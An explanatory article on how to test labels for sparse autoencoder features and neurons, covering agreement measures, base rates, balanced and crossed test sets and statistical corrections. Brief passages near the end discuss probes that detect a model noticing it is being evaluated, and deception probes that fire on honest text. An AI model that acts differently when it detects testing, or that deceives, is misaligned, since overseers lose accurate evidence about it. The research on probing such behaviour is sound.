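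Most of the failures occur because features activate on few texts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 10 texts out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. A label that covers only five of the ten has a mean activation difference of 0.9995, against 1 for the correct label, because the five missed texts are averaged with 9,990 texts where the activation is 0. Its F1 is 0.67 and its Pearson correlation is 0.71. The correlation is lower than the mean difference because it includes the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of texts the label covers, and this factor shrinks when a label covers fewer texts.

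The simulated neurons show the same pattern for labels that are too broad. When the neuron was active on 49.9% of inputs, extra labels lowered accuracy by 0.499, and when it was active on 0.01%, they lowered it by 0.0001. F1 fell by about a third in both cases. When the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except positive predictive value passed the extra labels test. Sparse autoencoder features are usually much rarer than that in ordinary text, so a high accuracy or AUC on such text is weak evidence for their labels.

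Deleting labels at random may not resemble replacing "pet" with "dog", so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five measures passed. They also used units whose correct concept they already knew to test how well each measure ranked correct unit-concept pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. The mean activation difference scored 0.70 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

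Sensitivity scored 0.80 on that task, almost the same as F1, even though it had failed the missing labels test. Perhaps most of the incorrect concepts were unrelated to the unit, and even a weak measure would usually score "dog" above "bridge" for a dog detector. The units were mostly from final layers, and the researchers warn that hidden ones may differ. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the two tests, whose results follow largely from the arithmetic of rare concepts.

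### A measure that passes and still misleads

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary and not sufficient, and cosine similarity shows why. Its formula is

cos(a, c) = Σ a_i c_i / (√Σ a_i² √Σ c_i²).

For the pets neuron with activations of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the cosine similarity is 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". Adding 1 to every activation lowers the similarity for "pet" to 0.89 and raises it for "animal" to 0.95, even though the neuron distinguishes the pictures exactly as well as before. A high average activation raises the cosine similarity of labels that fit every picture.

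Oikarinen and colleagues did the same to units in a model trained on bird photographs. In their table, the ranking score for cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 (their text gives 0.99 and 0.01), while the scores for every other measure stayed the same. They recommend Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first. The problem should be small for a feature that is zero on nearly every token, since its average is already close to zero, but some features are active much more often.

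A practical drawback of Pearson correlation is that someone has to judge whether the concept is present even in inputs where the feature doesn't activate. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that judging a whole image dataset would cost about $600 per neuron and label. A small random sample is cheaper but may not contain the concept at all. They instead sampled promising images more often and gave each one a proportionally smaller weight to correct the bias. This method needed about 30 times fewer judgments for similar accuracy.

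The study's paid raters had a measured error rate of 13%. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a concept, such raters would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. A poor correlation between ratings and activations can therefore result from rater errors even when the label is accurate. The study reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five by combining several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the image is to contain the concept.

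Texts written by a language model are cheaper, but researchers often treat them as containing the concept and everything else in a dataset as lacking it. Some of the other texts will contain the concept too, so their labels for it are missing. The mean activation difference changes little when such labels are missing, which makes it convenient here, but for the same reason it can't show that a feature's label is too narrow. As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity from generated texts and positive predictive value from real ones, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

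### Agreement by activation strength

All of these measures produce one number per label, and that number can hide a large difference between strong and weak activations. Templeton and colleagues made the difference visible with graded ratings. They took about 1,000 activations of each of several features and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label matched the text:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant throughout the context.
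- 1: it is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the active token.
- 2: it is loosely related to the active text, or related to the context nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text.

They then plotted the ratings against activation strength. The strongest activations of the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They chose these features for their straightforward labels, which may well fit better than average.

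Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The autoencoder might separate features badly, overlapping directions might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong. The ratings alone don't distinguish between these explanations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the same pattern in a smaller model, where a feature relates to nuclear weapons at its highest activations and to international conflict more broadly at lower ones.

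How much this matters depends on how many activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. It also objects that Anthropic showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, without giving the share of activations in each. A made-up feature with 1,000 active texts shows what such intervals can conceal:

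| Activation strength | Active texts | Texts that fit the label | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (about 1) | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Medium (about 4) | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Strong (about 8) | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 314 | 31% |

Averaging the three bands gives 63%, twice the true overall figure, because the 50 strong texts count as much as the 800 weak ones. A researcher who samples the same number of texts from each band can avoid this by weighting each band's result by the total number of texts in that band, or by using bands with equal numbers of activations. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used bands similar to the latter, reporting how well labels identified active texts at different quantiles of activation for 1,000 random features.

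Another measure weights each text by its activation, which gives 54% in the example. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a measure like this, arguing that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) reports both versions for image features. Its "binary purity" is the share of activating images that belong to the most common class, and its "weighted purity" weights those images by activation strength.

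Weighting counts an activation of 8 eight times as much as an activation of 1, and it isn't clear that this is justified. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that activation strength is not yet well understood and by default records only whether a feature is active. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full range of activations did somewhat better than yes-or-no measures, probably because no single threshold suits every neuron. Bands are a reasonable compromise, since bands with equal numbers of activations require only that activations can be ranked by strength.

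Some researchers would ignore the weak band. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the largest ones affect the model most. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum activation when evaluating features, because a small value probably means that the feature has not detected anything. But a higher threshold adds misses, as it did for the Arabic feature. In the example above, if 400 of the test texts contain the concept, counting only strong activations raises positive predictive value from 31% to 98% but cuts sensitivity from 79% to 12%.

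## Designing balanced sets of text categories

Random samples of ordinary text are poorly suited to testing a label for a rare concept. If 1% of texts are about maths, a random sample of 70 has a 49% chance of containing none of them, and a researcher would need about 1,000 texts to get ten about maths. A balanced set avoids this problem by including the same number of texts from each of several chosen categories, such as ten each from maths, computer code, casual chat and any other category that might activate the feature.

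A balanced set gives every alternative to the label an equal chance to activate the feature. However, the set no longer resembles the text a model normally reads, and some measures of agreement depend heavily on that resemblance.

### An invented "mathematics" feature

Suppose a researcher tests a feature labeled "mathematics" on seven categories of ten texts each. A text counts as active if the feature's activation exceeds the threshold on at least one token. The results below are invented.

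| Category | Active texts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| Python code | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| URLs | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| Non-English text | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Social media posts | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Formal prose | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Conversation | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |

The feature is active on 8 of the 10 maths texts, so its sensitivity is 0.8. The 95% interval is about 0.49 to 0.94 by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The feature is also active on 6 of the 60 other texts, so its false-positive rate is 0.10. Eight of the 14 texts that activate it are about maths, which makes its positive predictive value 57%.

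The most useful result in the table is that five of the six false positives are Python texts, which the pooled false-positive rate doesn't show. A random sample of sixty non-maths texts might have included one Python text or none, and the label would have looked almost perfect. Results from a balanced set should therefore be reported separately for each category.

Ten texts per category are still too few to establish whether the feature responds more often to maths than to Python. If it responded equally often to both, a split of 8 to 5 in favour of maths, or a more lopsided one, would occur about 17% of the time. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, the researcher would need roughly 40 texts per category for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More texts also narrow the interval for sensitivity, to 0.67–0.89 when 40 of 50 texts activate the feature and to 0.71–0.87 when 80 of 100 do.

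### Base rates

Maths makes up a seventh of this set but perhaps 1% of real text. Let π be the share of real texts that contain the concept, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Then

positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.01, s = 0.8 and f = 0.10, the share of activating texts that are about maths is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7.5%. More than 90% of the texts that activate the feature would be unrelated to maths, although most of the active texts in the balanced set were about maths.

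| Measure | Balanced set | 1% of texts are maths |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 7.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between "maths" and "active" | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, uses it to compare ways of answering yes-or-no questions about features, because guessing scores 0.5 regardless of how many of the right answers are yes. Because the score doesn't depend on that proportion, a label with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 can still be wrong about most of the activations it predicts in real text.

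The 7.5% figure has a problem of its own. It assumes that the false-positive rate in real text is also 0.10, but that rate came from a set in which Python made up a sixth of the non-maths texts. A better estimate weights each category by how common it is. If w is a category's share of real text and r is the share of its texts on which the feature is active, then

positive predictive value = (w × r for maths) / (sum of w × r over all categories).

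Suppose real text is 1% maths, 2% Python, 1% URLs and 96% other text. Maths contributes 0.008 to both the numerator and the denominator of the positive predictive value. Python adds 0.010 to the denominator and URLs add 0.001. If the feature is never active on the other text, the positive predictive value is 0.008 / 0.019, or 42%.

Assuming that the feature is never active on ordinary prose is a strong assumption, though. If it were active on 2% of ordinary prose texts, a sample of 40 would still have a 45% chance of showing no activity. Because ordinary prose makes up nearly all real text, that 2% would lower the positive predictive value from 42% to 21%. A small balanced set can show that a feature confuses maths with Python, but checking that it is inactive on ordinary prose requires a large random sample of real text. The researcher only has to read the texts in that sample that activate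 the feature.

Balancing a test set by feature activity instead of topic distorts estimates of sensitivity. *Beyond Token Scale* balances by activity, testing each label on four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. In text that is 1% maths, with a false-positive rate of 0.10, the invented feature would be active on 10.7% of texts. Maths would make up 7.5% of the active texts and 0.2% of the inactive ones. Calculating sensitivity from equal numbers of active and inactive texts would therefore give about 97%, when the true figure is 80%. The design is fine for checking how well a label separates active passages from inactive ones, but estimating sensitivity requires weighting the two groups by their real frequencies.

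### Choosing the categories

A balanced set can expose an error in a label only if it includes a category that tests for that error. The choice of categories should therefore start from the rival labels. For "mathematics", these might be "text with many symbols", "technical writing", "numbers" and "equations". Python and URLs test the first, and formal prose tests the second to some extent. Nothing in the table tests the third, but timetables, phone numbers and football scores would. To separate maths from the symbols that usually come with it, the set needs a crossed design, in which each occurs without the other.

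An informal exercise with GPT-2 Small, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how a category can be too broad. Its first round used the same seven categories as the table, with ten short texts in each, which the author wrote with help from a language model. The non-English category held one greeting in each of ten languages. A feature that detected French perfectly could be active on only one of those ten texts, so it would look like a failed non-English feature. The next round, described in *a black box made less opaque part 2*, used separate groups for Spanish, French and German.

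Categories can also overlap. One of the formal sentences in that exercise reports a correlation with "(p < 0.05)", which is mathematical notation by most readings. One of the Python texts is a one-line function that computes a quadratic. If a maths feature is active on either text, the scoring counts a false alarm, even though the activation may fit the feature's label. Someone should judge each text against every concept under test, regardless of its category, before looking at the activations.

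The categories should differ as little as possible except in topic. If the maths texts are all bare expressions and the prose categories are complete sentences, they also differ in length, punctuation and capitalisation. Texts that a language model writes from a single prompt often share an opening or a recurring phrase, which creates a similar problem.

Cutting texts out of longer documents can also create a pattern, depending on how it is done. Chen found that Neuronpedia's stored examples for a GPT-2 Small dictionary are 17-token windows centred on the feature's strongest activation. Across 500 random features, 91.3% of the activating examples peaked on the middle token. A rule that always predicts activity on the middle token, without using the label, had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. When Chen cut new 64-token windows with the peak at a random position, the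 rule's correlation fell to 0.003. Designers of category sets should therefore cut the texts in every category the same way, without reference to where the feature is active.

### Near misses and hard negatives

Most texts that lack a concept are easy test cases. Almost any maths label will correctly predict that the feature is inactive on "Let's catch up over coffee", so adding 100 such sentences would lower the false-positive rate without making the test harder. Near misses, which superficially resemble texts about the concept, are more informative. For "mathematics", they could include "The home side won 3–2", "Ring 555-0142 before 6:30" and "Money changed the equation between the brothers". The researcher should report near misses as a separate category, because the pooled false-positive rate depends on their share of the set, which is arbitrary.

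*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists methods that make a feature's description testable on held-out positives and hard negatives. People can write hard negatives by hand, but they tend to think of confusions that seem natural to them. Hard negatives can also come from a feature dictionary, because it contains features that resemble one another.

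For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to 50 examples on which the feature was active, 50 random examples on which it was inactive, and up to 50 harder examples on which it was inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction was active. Each example was one token together with up to 32 tokens before it. One language model wrote a label for the feature, and another used the label to predict which examples the feature was active on. The two models then swapped roles.

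For randomly chosen features from ordinary sparse autoencoders on eight models, the harder negatives lowered the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.68 with one pair of roles and from 0.76 to 0.68 with the other. The AUC fell for every model in both arrangements. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the harder negatives removed about 39% of the labels' apparent advantage over chance in the first arrangement and about 30% in the second.

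A hand-written near miss shows that a label is wrong if the feature is active on text that lacks the concept, whereas a hard negative from the dictionary shows it if the label predicts activity on text chosen because the feature is inactive there. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found separate apostrophe features for words like "we'll" and "don't". If the "don't" feature were labeled "apostrophes", random inactive text would rarely contradict the label, because most tokens aren't apostrophes. Text that activates the "we'll" feature would contradict it, because that text contains apostrophes but leaves the "don't" feature inactive. Hard negatives are therefore good at exposing labels that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow.

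Features with similar decoder directions can also have different meanings, so some of the harder examples may be no closer to the concept than random text. If so, the labels would do worse on text that is actually close to the concept than the reported drop suggests.

### From many tokens to one value per text

A feature has an activation on every token, but a category test needs one value per text, usually the maximum or the mean. For example, if a feature has an activation of 10 on one token of a 20-token text and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.5. If it has an activation of 0.6 on every token of another 20-token text, both are 0.6. The first text therefore scores much higher by maximum but slightly lower by mean.

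*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for raw internal states. The mean dilutes signals that occur on only a few tokens, while the maximum keeps them but is more sensitive to outliers. On three tasks about environmental, social and governance content, the maximum did best on two, and the state at the last token did best on the environmental one.

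The last token is a riskier choice for sparse features. In a causal language model, the last token's state can draw on the whole text, but a feature that detects a word may be active only on that word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested text classifiers trained on 20 features at a time. On all eight models, classifiers that used each feature's mean over tokens were 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate than those that used the last token. The two versions used slightly different lengths of text, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

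For a yes-or-no label test, it is often enough to check whether the feature was active anywhere in the text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) gives some support for this. Classifiers that summed each feature's activations over a text and converted the total to yes or no did better than classifiers based on word counts or on the model's raw states. With a cut-off of zero, this is the same test as "active on at least one token", because activations are never negative.

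Padding tokens can distort both the mean and the maximum activation of a text. Models process texts in batches, and software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts so that all texts in a batch are the same length. Suppose a maths text has 8 real tokens and a formal sentence has 20, both with a mean activation of 1, and the feature is inactive on padding. If the software pads the maths text to 20 tokens and the researcher averages over all of them, its mean drops to 0.4 while the formal sentence's mean stays at 1. The error is largest for the category with the shortest texts, so it can look like a difference in meaning. Padding doesn't dilute the maximum, but it can raise it if the feature is active on padding tokens. Excluding padding before computing either value prevents both errors.

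An early draft of the first round of the GPT-2 exercise contained this mistake, and category-specific features did not stand out. After the author removed the padding, they appeared in five of the seven categories at layer 6 and in all seven by layer 11.

The same draft contained a less obvious error. It averaged the model's internal states over a text before passing them to the sparse autoencoder, but it should have encoded each token and then averaged the results. The order matters because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a feature's row of the encoder gives 3 on one token and 0 on nine others, with a bias of −0.5. Encoding first gives 2.5 on one token and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.25. Averaging first gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which becomes 0, so the feature appears inactive even though it responded to one of the tokens.

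With this kind of encoder, averaging first can lower a feature's mean activation but never raise it. With other encoders, it can do either. A TopK encoder, for example, keeps only the k largest values. Suppose k is 1, and three features have values of 5, 3 and 0 on one token and 0, 3 and 5 on the next. The encoder keeps the first feature on the first token and the third feature on the second. The averages are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so averaging first keeps only the middle feature, which was active on neither token.

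After the exercise was corrected to encode each token's state before averaging, all seven categories had at least one category-specific feature from layer 6 onwards. The correction was right regardless of the results, because the autoencoder was trained on the states of single tokens. Averaging first is correct for an autoencoder trained on averages, such as the chunk-level ones in *Beyond Token Scale*.

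The token at the start of the text can distort activations even more than padding. Many dictionaries are meant for text that starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets without this token, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was present. Without it, the first real token's internal state was 29.4 times as long as the median for the others, and that token received a median of 84% of all the activation in the dictionary. In a ten-token text, a state that long would dominate any average, and a maximum would often reflect only what the first word activated.

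For GPT-2, it is sensible to add the special token, run the text, and leave out that token's position when computing the maximum or mean. This doesn't work for every model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the share of variance in internal states that lies along a single dominant direction; a high share is a sign of such outliers. Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. But when Llama ran without the special token, leaving out the first position only reduced the share from 98% to 91%, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed above 99% even with the default settings.

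### Chance and search

Eight of 10 against 6 of 60 looks like a real difference, and Fisher's exact test puts a number on it. Suppose 14 of the 70 texts activate the feature and topic is irrelevant. The probability that at least eight of those 14 are maths texts is

p = Σ C(10, k) × C(60, 14 − k) / C(70, 14), summed over k = 8, 9 and 10,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is about 0.000012. If the researcher had picked the feature and its label before seeing these texts, that is strong evidence of an association with maths. It isn't evidence for the exact wording, since a label like "symbolic notation" would probably do well on the same data.

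Suppose instead that the researcher had no feature in mind, ran the 70 texts through a dictionary of 24,576 features, and looked for any feature that favoured any of the seven categories. That makes 172,032 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by this number, which gives about 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the corrected result is no evidence. The calculation also shows that at most about 2 feature–category pairs would be expected to do this well by chance. The actual number would probably be lower, because many features are active on too few of the texts to get such a small p-value.

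A finding can still be significant after correcting for the search. A feature active on 7 of 10 maths texts and none of the other 60 has a p-value of about 0.0000001, or 0.017 after the same correction. The invented feature fails because it has six false alarms and because, with only ten texts per category, few possible results are extreme enough to remain significant after correction.

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false finding, which is stricter than necessary for someone who wants a list of promising features. False discovery control limits the expected share of false findings in the list. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share (say 10%), and keeps the first k. With 172,032 comparisons, the invented feature would make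 the list if at least 21 pairs had p-values as low as its own, because chance alone would produce about two such pairs, roughly 10% of the 21.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied this procedure to sparse autoencoder features separately within each of their tasks. The researcher's target, such as 10%, then applies on average to each task's list, but not to a few features picked out afterwards because their labels look interesting.

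The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent, or dependent only in certain ways, but features from one dictionary can be correlated in complicated patterns. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of each feature that have the same correlations with the other features but no connection of their own to the topic. A classifier then receives both the originals and the copies. If a feature has no real connection to the topic, the original and its copy are equally likely to get the larger weight. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by a wide margin therefore estimates how many originals outweigh their copies by that margin through chance alone.

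Enkhbayar used 4,096 movie-review sentences to look for features connected to positive or negative sentiment. The search covered the 512 most active features in a 32,768-feature dictionary for the small model Pythia-70M. With a 10% target for false findings, the method kept 129 features. If the copies were accurate, at most about 13 of these would be false findings, on average. But Enkhbayar generated the copies by assuming that activations follow a bell curve. Sparse features don't, because they are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is approximate here. A feature can also miss the cut-off simply because the data are too limited, so the results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal.

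### Held-out texts

A simpler way to handle a search is to run it on one set of texts and test the best match on another. If the researcher finds the "mathematics" feature in one set of 70 texts and gets the same table from 70 new ones, the p-value of 0.000012 needs no correction, because the second test involved one feature and one label. This holds only if the new texts did not influence the choice of threshold, the wording of the label or any decision to drop an awkward category.

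*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a three-way split of 1,200 sequences, with 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for choosing each feature's concept and 20% for judging the result. It considers only concepts that occurred at least 60 times in the part used for choosing, and it compares features with controls that were active equally often. Such controls are also useful in category tests, because a feature that is active on half of all texts will be active on about five of ten maths texts even if it has nothing to do with maths. Guo and colleagues also split their data, selecting features on 7,063 prompts and taking their measurements from another 1,755.

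A finding made after looking at the data is much more convincing if it holds up in a pre-planned test on new data. Chen found such a rule, which predicted the right answers in a label-scoring test from the way the software had built the questions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.905. Chen then froze the rule, committed to an analysis in advance, and tested the rule on 500 features that had not been used to find it. Its balanced accuracy on these was 0.902.

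Held-out texts have to differ in content from the texts used to write the labels. Two halves of one article share a topic, an author and probably several phrases, so writing a label from one half and testing it on the other doesn't show whether the label holds for new content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing labels and testing them.

Tokens in the same text are even more closely related. A researcher with ten maths texts of 100 tokens each might be tempted to report a sample of 1,000, but the feature's activity on one token of a proof says a lot about its activity on the next. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

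n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of tokens, m is the number per text and ρ is the correlation between tokens of the same text. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 tokens are worth about 48 independent ones. Fisher's test on raw token counts would therefore give a p-value that is far too small. The safer practice is to use one value per text, or to treat whole texts as the units when estimating uncertainty. For one of their intervals, the researchers behind the massive-activations study had 65,535 activations from 87 articles, and they resampled the articles.

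Rewordings increase the number of texts but not the number of separate ideas. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part of the series, reports 688 texts in the second round of the GPT-2 exercise. These formed 241 matched sets, most with three versions of one idea, so they covered only 241 separate ideas.

### Counting inside minus outside

The GPT-2 exercise ranked features by a "specialist score", which is the number of texts inside a category on which the feature's activation is at least 5, minus the number outside it. The score is simple, but it subtracts counts from groups of different sizes. With ten texts inside the category and 60 outside, a low false-positive rate can cancel out perfect sensitivity.

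| Feature | Inside | Outside | Specialist score | Difference in rates | F1 | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active | 2 of 10 | 0 of 60 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| Active on every text inside | 10 of 10 | 9 of 60 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.0000002 |
| Invented "mathematics" | 8 of 10 | 6 of 60 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.000012 |

The score ranks a feature that misses 80% of the category above one that misses none of it, and gives the rarely active feature the same value as the invented "mathematics" feature. Subtracting shares instead of counts corrects the ranking. The p-values differ even more. After correction for 172,032 comparisons, the feature active on all ten texts still has a p-value of 0.04, while up to 3,200 pairs could match the rarely active feature by chance.

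In the first round, the best maths features scored 6, 9, 8 and 6 at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. The best features for URLs, non-English text, formal prose and conversation scored only 1 or 2 at every layer. A feature scores 9 only if it is active on at least nine texts inside the category and at most one outside, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, even after a search through four layers. A score of 2 is very hard to interpret without the inside and outside counts, because it could come from any row in the table except the middle one, or from a feature active on all ten texts inside and eight outside.

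The author acknowledges that the threshold of 5 was somewhat arbitrary, but argues that this matters little because it is the same for every feature and category. But features differ in their typical activation strength, so a fixed threshold can count one feature's weakest activations and ignore most of another's. The problem grew when the third part applied the same threshold to Gemma 2 9B, which the author found to have much higher overall activation levels than GPT-2 Small. Setting a separate threshold for each feature, using texts outside the test, would make the scores easier to compare.

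The second part also changed the comparison group. When it scored a feature on maths written in symbols, it left out maths written in words, because a maths feature might well be active on both. This is reasonable if the label is "mathematics", but it removes the near misses most needed to test the label "mathematical symbols".

The most informative result was that the first round's features responded weakly to most of the second round's texts. The main exceptions were complex maths written in symbols and social media posts with emojis, which looked most like the original texts. Chance is a poor explanation for why a feature with a score of 9 failed on the new texts. More likely, the original ten texts in each category shared wording and symbols as well as a topic, and the features had been responding to that wording and those symbols. A correction for multiple comparisons can't detect this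 problem, because the association with the original texts was real.

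## Telling a concept from the surface cues that accompany it

Even when a test set has equal numbers of maths texts and casual chats, the two groups differ in vocabulary, symbols, length and style as well as topic. If a feature is active on the maths and inactive on the chats, any of these differences could be the reason. Statisticians call such properties confounded, because they occur together and the data can't show which one matters. More texts of the same kind don't help. With a thousand maths texts full of equals signs and a thousand chats without any, a researcher could measure precisely how often the feature is active on each group, but couldn't tell whether it responds to maths or to equals signs.

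### Crossing topic with symbols

The obvious alternative label for the invented "mathematics" feature is "arithmetic operators", meaning signs such as + and =. A crossed design distinguishes between the two labels by using one group of texts, called a cell, for each combination of topic (mathematical or not) and operators (present or absent). The results below are also invented.

| Cell | Example | Active texts |
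|---|---|---|
| Maths with operators | "3x + 2 = 11, so x = 3" | 24 of 25 |
| Maths without operators | "Every multiple of four is even" | 1 of 25 |
| Other text with operators | "Good coffee = fresh beans + patience" | 23 of 25 |
| Other text without operators | "Good coffee takes fresh beans and patience" | 0 of 25 |

Adding operators raises the activation rate by 92 points, from 4% to 96% in the maths texts and from 0% to 92% in the others. Changing the topic to maths raises it by only 4 points, with or without operators. With 25 texts per cell, each of these effects has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the effect of topic could be zero. These results refute the label "mathematics". A researcher who tested only maths texts with operators and other texts without them would have accepted the label, because they would have found a sensitivity of 96% and no false positives.

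The average effects can hide important differences, so it is better to report all four cells:

| What activates the feature | Maths, operators | Maths, no operators | Other, operators | Other, no operators | Effect of operators | Effect of topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 24 | 1 | 23 | 0 | 92 | 4 |
| Maths in any notation | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 92 |
| Only maths with operators | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
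| Either maths or operators | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The last two features have the same average effect, but one misses nearly all maths written in words and the other almost none.

A crossed design separates only the properties it crosses. The feature might respond to any unusual symbol, for example, and testing that would require texts with "&" or "%". Each extra yes-or-no property doubles the number of cells, so five properties would need 32 cells and 800 texts. It is more practical to cross the label with its most plausible rivals one at a time and keep everything else as similar as possible. The two coffee sentences, for example, express the same idea in nearly the same words.

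Examples of some combinations of concept and surface cue are hard to find. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, that are meant to detect whether a prompt is testing the model or asking for help. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, but benchmark questions also have rigid templates such as multiple choice, so a probe could learn to detect the template instead. The paper therefore varies a prompt's purpose and format independently. For tests in a casual format, it uses the opening turns of conversations from a dialogue dataset as a stand-in. These turns may not count as tests, in which case a probe that didn't flag them as tests would be correct, and the result would wrongly suggest that the probe depends on format.

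### Words, scenes and recited lies

Words can be harder cues to spot than symbols, which are easy, because the same word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares feature activations on different senses of the same word. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer did not distinguish the senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. Feature 5132 at layer 8 failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell".

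The paper concludes that feature 5132 encodes word form, but the feature is active on 232 unrelated words, so it can't be encoding the form of any one of them. It could be encoding a part of speech or the word's position in the text. Keeping the word fixed while changing its meaning shows that meaning makes little difference to the activation, but it doesn't identify what does.

A cue can also be a whole setting. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three features of a Llama model that ranked highest in a search for boredom, excitement and confusion. The boredom feature promotes "wait" and "patience", the excitement feature promotes "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the confusion feature promotes "street" and "sidewalk". The paper reclassifies all three as features for scenes. Promoted tokens don't establish what activates a feature, but they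 suggest which settings to vary independently of the emotion in test passages. For example, passages about a dull concert and a thrilling phone call at home would help distinguish a feature for excitement from one for festivals.

Testing a feature only on text that has the surface cues but lacks the concept can still be informative. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, tests existing deception probes on honest text that looks deceptive, including sarcasm, a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, a medieval peasant with false beliefs about the world, and a translator working on someone else's lie. The probes often fired on these texts. Whether that is an error depends on the label. Firing on the translated lie is correct for a probe labelled "text that contains a lie" but wrong for one labelled "the model intends to deceive."

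### One neuron, three concepts

A dataset can also confound a label, because its texts share a source and a style. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* examines neuron 221 in the model's last layer using several collections of sentences. In a collection from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about what songs meant. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles".

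Two annotators looked at the ten most strongly activating sentences for each of 25 neurons, mixed in with random sets of sentences. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, and they found patterns in 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual. But the annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in the model's internal state, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

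The paper's main explanation is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's internal state, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the top ten differ from one dataset to another.

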